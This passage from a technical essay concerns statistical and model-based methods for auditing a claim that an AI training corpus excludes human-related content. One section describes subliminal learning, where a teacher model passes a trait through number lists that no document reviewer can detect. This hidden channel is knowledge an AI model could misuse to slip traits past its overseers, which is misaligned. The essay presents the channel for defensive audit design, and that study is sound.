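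The auditor can measure wrongful removals by labelling a random sample of the removed documents from each source and subject. Heavy losses in a subject the developer needs also raise the risk of leakage, because they give the engineers a reason to raise the threshold there or let the source skip the filter.

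## Estimating by sampling how much remains

An auditor who knows the filter's recall still doesn't know how much human-related content is in the kept set, because someone may have left a source unfiltered or added one later. The auditor therefore reads a random sample of documents from the committed corpus and calculates how much leakage the whole kept set could contain. A few hours of reading can reveal heavy contamination, but showing that a corpus meets a strict tolerance takes years of work.

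### What a sample with no finds allows

Suppose an auditor reads n random documents and finds nothing human-related. If the true leakage rate is p, the probability that all n documents are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

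p ≈ 3/n

In the earlier example, the kept set has 1 billion documents, and the tolerance of 1 in 100,000 allows 10,000 of them to be human-related. After reading 3,000 documents and finding them all clean, the auditor can say only that the leakage rate is probably below 0.1%. The set could still contain up to about 1 million leaked documents, 100 times the limit. To lower the bound to the tolerance, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 documents and find them all clean. At a minute each, this would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person working full time.

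The size of the corpus hardly affects this calculation. A sample of 3,000 documents gives the same bound on the leakage rate for a corpus of 1 million as for one of 1 billion. A developer therefore can't dismiss a sample of 300,000 for being only 0.03% of the larger corpus.

A minute per document may be too optimistic. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to check web text in many languages, usually 100 lines at a time. An English speaker needed less than two minutes for 100 well-formed English sentences, but someone who didn't know the language could need two hours. A document of 1,000 tokens has roughly 40 sentences, so it could take from under a minute to about 50 minutes.

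The corpus also has to contain far fewer leaked documents than the tolerance permits to have a good chance of passing. If it contained 5,000, half the permitted number, a sample of 300,000 documents would contain 1.5 of them on average, and the probability of finding none would be only 22%. The corpus would need fewer than about 2,300 leaked documents to pass more often than not. The auditor can make passing more likely by allowing one leaked document in the sample, but would then have to read about 474,000 documents.

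### When the sample contains leaks

A sample with finds gives both a lower and an upper limit. The usual method for rare events is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For k finds in n documents, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more finds would have a probability of 5%. The upper limit, p, is the rate at which k or fewer finds would have a probability of 5%:

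Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i documents out of n. When k is 0, the left side is (1 − p)^n, so the formula gives the same bound as before. The table shows the results for a sample of 3,000 from the kept set of 1 billion. Each limit holds separately with 95% confidence.

| Finds in 3,000 documents | Best estimate of leaked documents | Lower limit | Upper limit |
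|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
| 1 | 333,000 | 17,000 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 273,000 | 2.6 million |
| 10 | 3.3 million | 1.8 million | 5.6 million |

Finding one leak in 3,000 documents is enough to reject the claim at this confidence level, because the lower limit of 17,000 exceeds the permitted 10,000. If the corpus only just met the tolerance, a sample of this size would contain a leak about 3% of the time. An auditor who wanted more certainty could read another 3,000 documents.

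Large failures show up even sooner. If 2% of the kept set were human-related, as with the earlier filter that had 99% recall, a sample of 150 documents would have a 95% chance of containing at least one leak. Reading that sample would take two and a half hours.

Even a sample of 300,000 documents can leave the question undecided. Finding no human-related documents would support the claim, finding seven or more would refute it, and finding one to six would do neither. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree beforehand on what to do after an inconclusive result, since each will be tempted to interpret it in its own favour.

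A recent check of language corpora shows why a small count needs an interval. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, and found that they represent meaning in similar ways. Leaked English in the non-English corpora could have explained the similarity, so they sampled 5,000 lines from the corpus for each of 13 languages and ran a language classifier on them. In the eight main languages other than English, at most 0.1% of the lines (about five) were English, but in Swahili the figure was 1.54%.

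Zhou and colleagues concluded that a 1,000-megabyte corpus in one of the main languages contained at most about 1 megabyte of English. That figure is the estimate for Hindi, which had the highest rate, with 5 English lines in a sample of 5,000. But the upper limit for Hindi is about 0.21%, or 2.1 megabytes. For the five languages with no English lines in their samples, the upper limit is still 0.06%.

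Their argument still holds after this correction, because they compared the leakage with 5 megabytes, the smallest amount of text on which any model they studied had been trained. This comparison justifies their tolerance, whereas a round number such as 1 in 100,000 would be arbitrary. However, they relied entirely on the classifier's labels, and these intervals don't account for its mistakes.

### The elusion test in legal document review

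Lawyers have used a similar test for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search a vast number of its own documents for those relevant to the case. Software ranks the documents, people read the most promising ones, and the rest go unread. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of the unread documents that are relevant:

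elusion = relevant unread documents / all unread documents

To estimate elusion, reviewers read a random sample of the documents they plan to leave out. A leakage rate is the same measure applied to a corpus, with the kept set in place of the documents left out.

According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 became a popular sample size in this field because it gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is of little use when the true rate is a small fraction of 1%. If reviewers find nothing relevant in a sample of 2,399 unread documents, the elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) could still be as high as about 0.125%, or 1,250 documents out of 1 million.

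Whether 1,250 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the reviewers have already found. If they have found 5,000, they have at least 80% of the total, but if they have found 500, they may have only 29%. Grossman and Cormack (2021) object in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* to vendors who treat such samples as precise measurements of recall. In their view, a sample of 385 or 2,400 may reveal a serious failure but can't guarantee success.

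Lewis and colleagues describe a further problem with a common rule called "accept on zero", under which reviewers stop if a sample contains nothing relevant. If it does contain something relevant, they use the sample to train the software further, continue the review, and later draw another sample. Because they stop at the first sample with nothing relevant in it, they are more likely to stop on one that missed the remaining relevant material by chance.

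A developer could pass an audit of an exclusion claim by repeating it until a sample happens to contain no leaks. Suppose the leakage rate is exactly at the tolerance, and after each failed audit the developer deletes only the documents the auditor found, which barely changes the rate. Each new sample of 300,000 documents has a 5% chance of containing no leaks, so the chance that at least one of five audits passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

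A developer should be allowed to repair a corpus and try again, but the auditor needs a stricter test each time. The auditor can divide the 5% risk among the attempts in advance, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The first attempt would then need about 369,000 clean documents and the second about 438,000. The auditor should publish every failed attempt along with the successful one.

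### Readers who miss leaks

All of these calculations assume that readers recognise every human-related document they see. If they catch only 80%, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), because a leaked document must be both sampled and noticed. For a sample of 3,000 documents, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or 1.25 million leaked documents. To support the tolerance, the readers would need to read about 375,000 documents without finding a human-related one.

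The auditor can measure how much readers miss by mixing documents known to be human-related into the sample they review. If the readers catch 80 out of 100 of these, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound to about 0.14%. The planted documents should resemble the ones a filter would miss, such as a proof with a single line of thanks.

Even experts often disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack estimate that an expert who judged a whole legal collection would score about 65% on both recall and precision when measured against a second expert's judgments. Relevance to a lawsuit may be harder to define than human-related content, but if a reader caught only 65% of the leaks, the bound for 3,000 documents would rise to about 0.15%.

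If the aim is to lower the bound, the auditor can save time by having each document read once, measuring the readers' recall, and having a second person confirm only the few finds. Two readers who each independently catch 80% of human-related documents would together catch 96%, which reduces the sample needed from 375,000 documents to about 312,000. But reading the smaller sample twice takes 10,400 hours, compared with 6,250 hours for reading the larger one once.

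Average recall can be high even if readers miss most of the human-related content in a language that none of them know. Kreutzer and colleagues tested how well volunteers could judge text in languages they didn't know well. On one dataset, the volunteers agreed with proficient speakers on 79% of lines when they only had to say whether a line was acceptable. On another, where the task was easier, they agreed on 98% even when using all the error categories. Checking whether a line is in the right language is much easier than recognising human-related content, so neither figure justifies using readers who don't know the language.

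Readers' expectations can also bias the result. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know how others labelled a document to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's unconscious cues. Readers of the kept set know that a filter has passed every document, and after a thousand clean ones they may stop looking carefully. Mixing in known human-related documents also helps with this, as long as readers can't tell which ones they are.

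### Using a model as the judge

A language model could label 300,000 documents far faster than people, but false alarms would be a problem because almost every document in the kept set should be clean. Suppose a model catches 90% of human-related documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. If the kept set contains the permitted 10,000 leaked documents, the model will flag 9,000 of them along with about 1 million clean ones.

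In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening, where a test for a rare disease produces more false positives than true ones. For documents, it can be written as

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of leaks caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the model flags 0.100899% of the kept set. The formula gives (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.00001, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

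The correction works only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the auditor would overestimate the leakage by about 111,000 documents, 11 times the tolerance. To measure the rate more accurately, the auditor would have to run the model on documents that people had confirmed to be clean. Even with 10 million of these, the leakage estimate would be uncertain by about 22,000 documents in either direction. The formula can also give a negative leakage rate if the share of documents the model flags is below the assumed false-alarm rate.

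False alarms are a concern in published checks too. In *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues, 2023), a language classifier labelled 3.16% of the Norwegian training examples as English and 1.12% as Danish. Written Danish and Norwegian are so similar that some of the examples labelled Danish may well have been Norwegian, and the paper does not report that anyone read them to check.

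A model is much more useful for deciding what people should read. If readers read 5,000 random documents from the million or so the model flagged, they would expect to find about 45 real leaks. In 5,000 random documents from the whole kept set, they would probably find none.

### Reading more where leaks are likely

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the kept set into groups and takes a separate sample from each. Suppose a classifier scores all 1 billion documents for how likely they are to be human-related. The auditor puts the 10 million highest-scoring documents in one group and the other 990 million in a second.

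Readers find 40 human-related documents in a sample of 2,000 from the high-scoring group. That is 2%, so the group contains about 200,000 leaked documents, with a 95% interval from 143,000 to 271,000. Even the lower end is 14 times what the tolerance allows for the whole corpus, so the claim is false. The reading took about 33 hours. A simple random sample of 5,000 documents from the whole kept set would contain only one of those 200,000 on average and would miss them all 37% of the time.

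Readers find no human-related content in 3,000 documents from the low-scoring group. By the rule of 3/n, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 990,000 leaked documents in this group. The developer could delete the whole high-scoring group and lose only 1% of its corpus, but the auditor would still have to read about 300,000 of the remaining documents to confirm the claim.

Refuting an exclusion claim therefore takes far less work than confirming it. Finding many leaks in one well-chosen group is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it requires evidence about every group, including the very large group of documents that the classifier did not flag. The auditor cannot safely rely on the classifier's recall to rule out leaks there, because a classifier built like the developer's filter will probably miss many of the same documents.

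A large developer can afford the reading needed for confirmation. At $40 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $200,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a large model. A tolerance of 1 in a million would take ten times as much reading.

### Missed faces in CommonPool

An audit of CommonPool, a public collection of links to 12.8 billion web images with captions, shows how much a second detector can reduce manual review. CommonPool's download software blurs every face that a program called SCRFD has detected. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) checked how many faces SCRFD had missed.

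Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found at least one face and SCRFD found none. They checked all 1,445 by eye and confirmed human faces in 854. Another 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 were false detections. A rate of 854 in 100,000 implies about 109 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset, and they give a 95% interval of 100 million to 119 million.

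The developers did not claim that CommonPool contained no visible faces. If they had, the manual check of fewer than 1,500 images would have refuted the claim by a wide margin. They warned in *DataComp* (2023) that the face detector could fail and that the dataset was very likely to contain sensitive material, and their own comparison put SCRFD's recall at about 91%. Most of the missed faces were also small and low-quality, so many of those people would be hard to identify from the face alone.

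Hong and colleagues present the estimate as a minimum because it leaves out any face that both detectors missed. Nobody looked at the roughly 73,500 images in which neither detector found a face. If someone had checked a random 3,000 of those and found no faces, that would have put an upper limit of about 9 million on the number of additional images with missed faces. Checking such a sample takes little work and would have given the estimate an upper limit as well as a minimum.

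Their search for résumés is also likely to undercount. In a random 0.1% of the dataset, they used keywords to find 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible résumés, cover letters or similar documents that were not obviously fake. They matched 168 of these to real people by comparing details such as job titles and graduation years with public profiles. Scaling up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such images in the full dataset, excluding any that the keywords missed or whose owners had no public profile.

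### Importance sampling and prediction-powered inference

Importance sampling replaces the two groups with a separate probability for each document. The auditor is more likely to draw documents with high scores, then corrects for this by giving each find a weight. If q is the probability of picking a particular document on each draw, and the auditor makes n draws, then

estimated number of leaked documents = sum over the finds of 1/(n × q)

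Suppose the auditor makes 5,000 draws and is 100 times as likely to pick any one of the 10 million high-scoring documents as any one of the others. About half of the draws will come from the high-scoring group. If that group contains 200,000 leaked documents, the auditor can expect to find about 50 of them, compared with one leaked document in a simple random sample of the same size. The auditor would have to read 250,000 documents to find 50 with simple random sampling.

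Each find among the high-scoring documents counts for about 4,000 leaked documents, while a single find among the others would add about 400,000 to the estimate. To limit this effect, the auditor shouldn't make the sampling probabilities too unequal. In theory, a document's sampling probability should be proportional to the square root of the chance that it is human-related, so a document that is 10,000 times as likely to be a leak should be 100 times as likely to be drawn. Every document should have some chance of being drawn, because otherwise the auditor could never discover that the classifier was wrong about it.

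Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's labels for every document and a smaller number of human labels to correct them. The estimate is

(average model label for the whole corpus) + (average of human label minus model label in the sample)

Each label is 1 for human-related and 0 for clean. The second term removes the model's bias, even if nobody knows why the model makes its mistakes. The method saves work when the model's mistakes vary less than the labels do.

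The method therefore works well for the pool, where half of the documents in the example are human-related. If the model disagrees with readers on 4% of documents and errs equally often in each direction, 1,000 human labels combined with the model's labels give about the same precision as 6,250 human labels alone.

The method helps very little in the kept set. If 1 document in 100,000 contains a leak and the model raises false alarms on 1 in 1,000, the variance of the model's errors is about 100 times that of the true labels, so the basic method would do far worse than ignoring the model. A later version avoids this by giving unreliable model labels less weight, but in this example it would reduce the reading by less than 1%. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 in 100,000, the reduction would be about 40%. The method's usual intervals also assume that readers have found a reasonable number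 of leaks, so they are unreliable when readers have found none.

### What the sample should represent

A random sample of documents gives an estimate of the share of the corpus's documents that are human-related. If the tolerance is in tokens, the sample has to give more weight to long documents and to sources repeated during training.

The auditor can make both corrections when drawing the sample by picking each document with a probability proportional to its length in tokens times the number of times the model trains on it. The auditor then records what share of each document's tokens is human-related. The average share estimates the leakage rate in the text the model actually trains on.

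Suppose a kept set of 1 trillion tokens includes a collection of 1 billion tokens of worked mathematics problems, and 1% of the collection is chat between students. If everything else is clean, the leakage rate is 1 in 100,000. If training goes through the collection ten times and everything else once, the rate rises to about 1 in 10,000.

Kreutzer and colleagues' results show how much the choice of weights can affect an estimate. Fifty-one volunteers checked samples from 205 language-specific corpora in five large multilingual datasets, normally 100 random lines per corpus, to see whether they contained usable text in the labelled language. In mC4, a web dataset, an average of 72% of the lines were correct when every language counted equally. The figure was 93% when languages were weighted by size, because English and other large languages were nearly perfect. Neither figure is an unbiased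 estimate for the whole dataset, since the volunteers had concentrated on the smallest languages and those they could read.

Equal samples are still a good way to find a source that has gone badly wrong. In 15 of the 205 corpora, the volunteers found no correct lines. In a sample of 100, that means at most about 3% of the corpus was usable. A random sample of the whole dataset would have contained mostly good English, Russian and Spanish.

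In Kocur's Polish corpus, at least 6% of the text from the exempted library was too recent. If draws were weighted by length, a sample of 100 documents from that library would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but a sample of 3,000 from the whole corpus could have missed it about 30% of the time. An auditor should therefore sample at least 100 documents from every source in addition to the main sample, and weight the results when combining them.

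The calculations so far also assume that the auditor draws each document separately. A developer may find it easier to hand over whole websites or storage files, from which the auditor reads several documents each. Documents from one website tend to be alike, so the tenth page from a family blog reveals little that the first nine did not. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

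design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of documents read from each website, and ρ measures how similar documents from the same website are, from 0 if they are no more alike than random documents to 1 if each website's documents are either all human-related or all clean. Suppose the auditor reads 10 documents from each of 300 websites and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 3,000 documents give about as much information as 810 documents drawn independently. If they are all clean, the upper limit on the human-related share of the corpus is about 0.37% instead of 0.1%, or 3.7 million leaked documents instead of 1 million.

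The auditor can't measure ρ from a sample with no finds, so must assume a value or use the worst case. In the worst case, ρ is 1, the 3,000 documents count as only 300, and the limit rises to 1%. Drawing single documents at random from the committed corpus avoids the problem. If the developer can deliver only whole files, the auditor should ask for 3,000 files and read one random document from each.

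## What a clean corpus shows about the trained model

Suppose an auditor reads 300,000 random documents from the committed corpus, finds nothing human-related, and concludes that the leakage rate is below 1 in 100,000. The claim about the corpus is then well supported, but the developer made it in order to get a model with no knowledge of people, and the audit is only indirect evidence of that. The model might have learned a good deal from a small amount of leaked material, inferred facts about people from documents that the definition allows, or acquired traits from another model that generated some of its training data.

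### Learning from a small amount of text

In the earlier example, the kept set has about 1 trillion tokens, so a leakage rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow 10 million tokens about people, or about 75 long novels' worth of text. How much this matters depends partly on what the text is. Half a million acknowledgements of 20 tokens each would teach a model little beyond the convention of thanking colleagues, while the same amount of text from sales manuals would cover much of the knowledge needed to win approval for a bad design.

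Rathi and Radford's study of token-level filtering is some of the best evidence on how much a filter's mistakes matter. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. A classifier marked each token in a set of educational web pages as medical or not, and they then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on those pages. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them. For comparison, they also trained models on unfiltered pages and on a set with whole medical documents removed.

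After they replaced the medical tokens, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model would after training with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

The 7,000-fold figure is less exact than it sounds. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the largest model took roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the comparison seems to rely on extending a trend line to unfiltered models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained.

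Other tests support the same conclusion, though. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but they were not noticeably worse at unrelated subjects. One of them wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models could still tell medical words from other words, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model trained without human-related content might likewise detect that a diary is unfamiliar without understanding it.

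These results are encouraging for a developer with a little leakage, because the models failed the exams even though the filter was far from perfect. The filter disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. If medical text made up 5% of the pages and the filter missed a tenth of it, about 0.5% of the remaining tokens would be medical, which is 500 times a tolerance of 1 in 100,000.

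Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. A small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but further errors did less harm once the rate was high. If the same pattern holds at much lower error rates, which they did not test, the last few leaks could have a disproportionately large effect. They also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few samples that slip through.

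Other studies don't settle the question. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues each built filters that lowered scores on weapons-related questions, but by very different amounts. Models apparently learned some translation from foreign-language text that leaked into English corpora, but that text's share of the corpora was hundreds of times this tolerance.

None of these experiments establishes the minimum amount of text a model needs to learn a subject. A developer could estimate it by training several small models on the same clean corpus, adding a different amount of human-related text to each model's copy, and testing what each has learned about people. The developer would also have to vary the size of the corpus, because it is unclear whether the number of leaked tokens or their share of the corpus matters more. The results might not hold for a model a thousand times larger,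 but they would give the developer some basis for deciding how much human-related text to tolerate.

### Facts that no document states

Rathi and Radford used a classifier to find text that contains medical knowledge. They point out that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and a filter of this kind will let that text through.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case, in which a model has to infer a fact that appears in no training document. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on the distances between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris but was never identified as Paris in the documents. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

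They repeated this with five hidden cities and ten trained models. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between the local food and dishes from neighbouring countries, they put an average probability of 57% on the local food.

In another experiment, each training document showed the result of one coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence, so no small group of documents is enough to identify the coin. The models were often wrong when asked for a coin's bias, but Treutlein and colleagues could still tell from the probabilities they gave which of the two coins a model was trained on, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

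A corpus without human-related content could contain similar clues. In tables of electricity demand with no reference to people, demand still falls every night, rises early in the morning and drops on two days out of seven. A model that learned to predict such tables well would have learned something about how people organise their lives, even though the leakage rate would still be zero if the definition allows the tables.

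GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in its earlier training and only had to connect a new label to it. A model that had never read about people would have nothing to connect the electricity tables to, and might learn the weekly pattern without learning what causes it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against filters that remove one dangerous fact but keep everything around it than against a corpus that leaves out people entirely. It also suggests that a little leaked text about people could be worse in combination with a lot of harmless data than either would be alone, since the leaked text could explain the patterns in the data.

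The ability was unreliable in 2024. Treutlein and colleagues found that results varied a good deal between runs and prompts, and they thought models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

They repeated one of their five tasks with Meta's Llama 3 and got similar results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related skill, in which a model uses facts stated earlier in its training to make sense of later examples. It also cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples.

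An auditor who reads documents one at a time cannot find this kind of information, however large the sample is. The best response is to test the model on the patterns most likely to reveal people, and to stop the developer from inferring that the model contains no information about people because the corpus contains no human-related content.

### Data written by other models

Developers who want a corpus without human-related content may have a language model write it and then check the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

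In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often cats, even though an auditor reading the whole training set would find only numbers.

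Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from unrelated models. The numbers therefore seem to carry a pattern that only a very similar model can pick up, rather than a message that any reader could learn to decode.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is also fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original model unchanged. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In their experiments with open models, the effect was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles. Llama 3.1 did not show it.

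Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. So Nief and colleagues could study only the open models, where the effect had been inconsistent from the start.

Both findings are reassuring for a developer who trains a new model from scratch on another model's output. The new model begins with random weights, so it doesn't share a starting point with the teacher, and the developer trains the whole model. But neither team tested training on billions of documents.

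The risk is greater when a developer builds one version of a model from another. Suppose a developer trains a first version on a corpus without human-related content, then fine-tunes a copy on human ratings so that it explains its answers better. The developer then has the copy write a million geometry problems and fine-tunes the first version on them. The problems may contain nothing about people, but because both versions share a starting model, the first version could still pick up some of what the copy learned from its raters, especially if the developer uses LoRA.

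An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote each synthetic document, what that model was trained on, and whether it shares a starting point with the model under audit. It may also be possible to clean synthetic data. Nief and colleagues report that in experiments by Schrodi and colleagues, the student model did not pick up the teacher's traits when it did not learn from tokens that the two models would have predicted differently. But the student might have had the most to learn from those tokens. Data from a simple program avoids the problem, because the program has no traits to pass on.

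### Asking the model whether it has seen a text

Since all of these routes bypass a search of the documents, an auditor should also test the finished model. The event-recall questions that exposed some historical models are one kind of test. Membership inference is another, and asks whether a particular text was in the training data. Like Choi and colleagues' checkpoint tests, it looks for texts that the model predicts unusually well. The usual measure is perplexity:

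perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p(token))

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. Low perplexity is a hint that the model was trained on the text.

A model's success at predicting a text means little without a fair comparison. A nursery rhyme is easier to predict than a tax ruling, whether or not the model has seen either. The auditor therefore needs similar texts that were certainly not in the training data. People often use texts written after the model was trained, but the model may predict these worse simply because they contain new names and topics. To test whether a corpus contained a set of published diaries, an auditor would do better to compare them with unpublished diaries from the same years by the same sort of people, though few auditors have access to any.

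Two papers from November 2026 improve on the basic method. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, want to limit the number of false accusations. They split each document into passages, combine several measures like perplexity into a score for each passage, and combine those in a way that lets a few strongly recognised passages raise the score of the whole document. They then compare the document with others that the model has certainly not seen:

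p-value = (1 + number of unseen documents that score at least as high) / (number of unseen documents + 1)

With 99 unseen documents, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The calculation is valid only if the unseen documents are interchangeable with the tested documents that were not in the training data. When Niu and colleagues put too many long answers into the comparison set for a collection of medical questions, the share of false positives rose above their 10% limit in collections where few records had been in the training data.

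The method works much better on a whole collection than on a single document. Niu and colleagues tested it on scientific papers from the Pile, using a model with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data is public. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected only 15.6% of the papers the model had been trained on, compared with 4.2% for perplexity alone. When half of the papers in a collection of 100 had been in the training data, the method flagged the collection every time but identified fewer than 10% of those papers.

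Text from later training was easier to detect in one case. After a model had trained twice on a set of medical questions and answers, the method caught 53% of the records at the same rate of false alarms. This could help an auditor who suspects that a developer fine-tuned a clean model on users' conversations.

Lau and colleagues designed a test that doesn't need the model's probabilities, which many companies no longer provide. The model predicts a word in a document twice, once from the text before it and once with extracts from similar documents added in front. The extracts tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text and worsen them on text the model has partly memorised. The prediction changes at only about one position in ten, so the test concentrates on 16 promising positions in each document and needs at most 3,200 queries for 100 documents.

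On 11 open models, the test ranked a dataset from the training data above an unseen one about 95% of the time. Three earlier methods that also used only the model's output did so 56% to 73% of the time. The new test depends heavily on how a model responds, and it failed on some frontier models. Two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected word at only about 1% of positions. Very capable models also guess so many words correctly without the extracts that adding them makes little difference.

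Both methods can expose a false exclusion claim. If a model shows clear signs of training on 100 published diaries but not on 100 comparable unpublished ones, that is strong evidence against the developer's claim. Lau and colleagues caution that such evidence cannot by itself prove that a developer used a text, so the auditor should also check the corpus.

Neither method can confirm that a claim is true. An auditor has to choose which texts to test, and a corpus that meets the tolerance would contain hardly any of them. Even if it contained 10% of them, the result would be unreliable. Niu and colleagues' test flagged a collection of synthetic text only 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the collection's size, when a tenth of its documents had been in the training data. The test would flag about 5% of collections by chance even if none of their documents had been in the training data.

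### When the model shows no knowledge of people

If a model fails every question about people, it may have learned nothing about them. It may also have learned something that it cannot express, or the auditor may have asked in the wrong way.

Nief and colleagues' results show that a test can miss nearly all of a training effect if it omits one line of text used in training. They trained a model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard opening instruction that gave the model's name. At the best setting, 50.4% of the trained model's answers about animals mentioned wolves when the test included the same instruction. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training.

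A model can also have learned things that its output doesn't show. One trained only on equations cannot answer a question in English, whatever it has learned. Further training can bring out such knowledge. Rathi and Radford treated an unfiltered model with an "unlearning" method, which disrupts a finished model's handling of a subject. The model then predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, so on a simple test it would have appeared to have learned the least about medicine. But when they trained the models on medical articles, it needed 13 times less text to catch up with an ordinary model than the model trained with medical tokens replaced did, so the knowledge had still been there.

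An auditor could do the same with the model under audit, training a copy on diaries and measuring how quickly it improves. The auditor again needs a suitable model to compare it with. A model trained on physics papers will improve faster on diaries than one trained only on the output of a simple program, because it has already learned English. The fairest comparison might be a smaller model trained on physics papers that people have checked line by line, though the difference in size would make the result harder to interpret.

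### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Auditors should use the corpus audit to judge whether the exclusion claim is true, because the claim is about the corpus. Tests of the model help show whether the exclusion achieved its purpose and where the auditors may have missed something. The table applies when the audit has produced a clear result.

| Corpus audit | Tests of the model | What to conclude | What to do next |
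|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage within the tolerance | No sign of knowledge about people | The claim is well supported, and the model probably knows little about people in the areas tested | Publish the tests as well as the results, so that others can try harder ones |
| Leakage within the tolerance | Signs of knowledge about people | The audit missed something, the developer used data outside the committed corpus, or the model inferred the knowledge from permitted text | Search the corpus for the source of each answer, and check the later training data and any teacher models |
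| Leakage above the tolerance | No sign of knowledge about people | The claim is false, though the leakage may have done little harm | Clean the corpus and retrain, or withdraw the claim |
| Leakage above the tolerance | Signs of knowledge about people | The claim is false, and the model may well have a human model | Treat the model like any other that has learned from human text |

If the model passed its tests, a developer in the third row may be right to argue that the leakage does not matter. But this differs from the developer's original claim, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

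The second row is the hardest to interpret. A specific answer is the most useful kind because someone can trace it, as Luo and colleagues did with two of TypewriterLM's anachronisms. If the model instead shows only a general ability to predict what people will approve of, the auditor has no phrase to search for, but could ask the developer to train a small model without the most suspicious sources and see whether the ability disappears.

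How much an auditor can rely on the first row depends on how often the tests would detect a model that does know about people. Suppose that after the corpus audit, an auditor sees a 20% chance that the model has a substantial human model. If the tests would detect one 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, a positive result raises that chance to 75%, and a negative result lowers it to about 10%. If the tests would detect one only 10% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance only from 20% to 19%.

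An auditor can estimate the detection rate by running the same tests on models that are known to have learned about people. The small models that a developer trains to choose its tolerance would work well, because each was trained on a known amount of human-related text. The testers should not know which model is which. If they cannot pick out the one trained on a thousand diaries, their failure to find anything in the developer's model is very weak evidence that it learned nothing about people.
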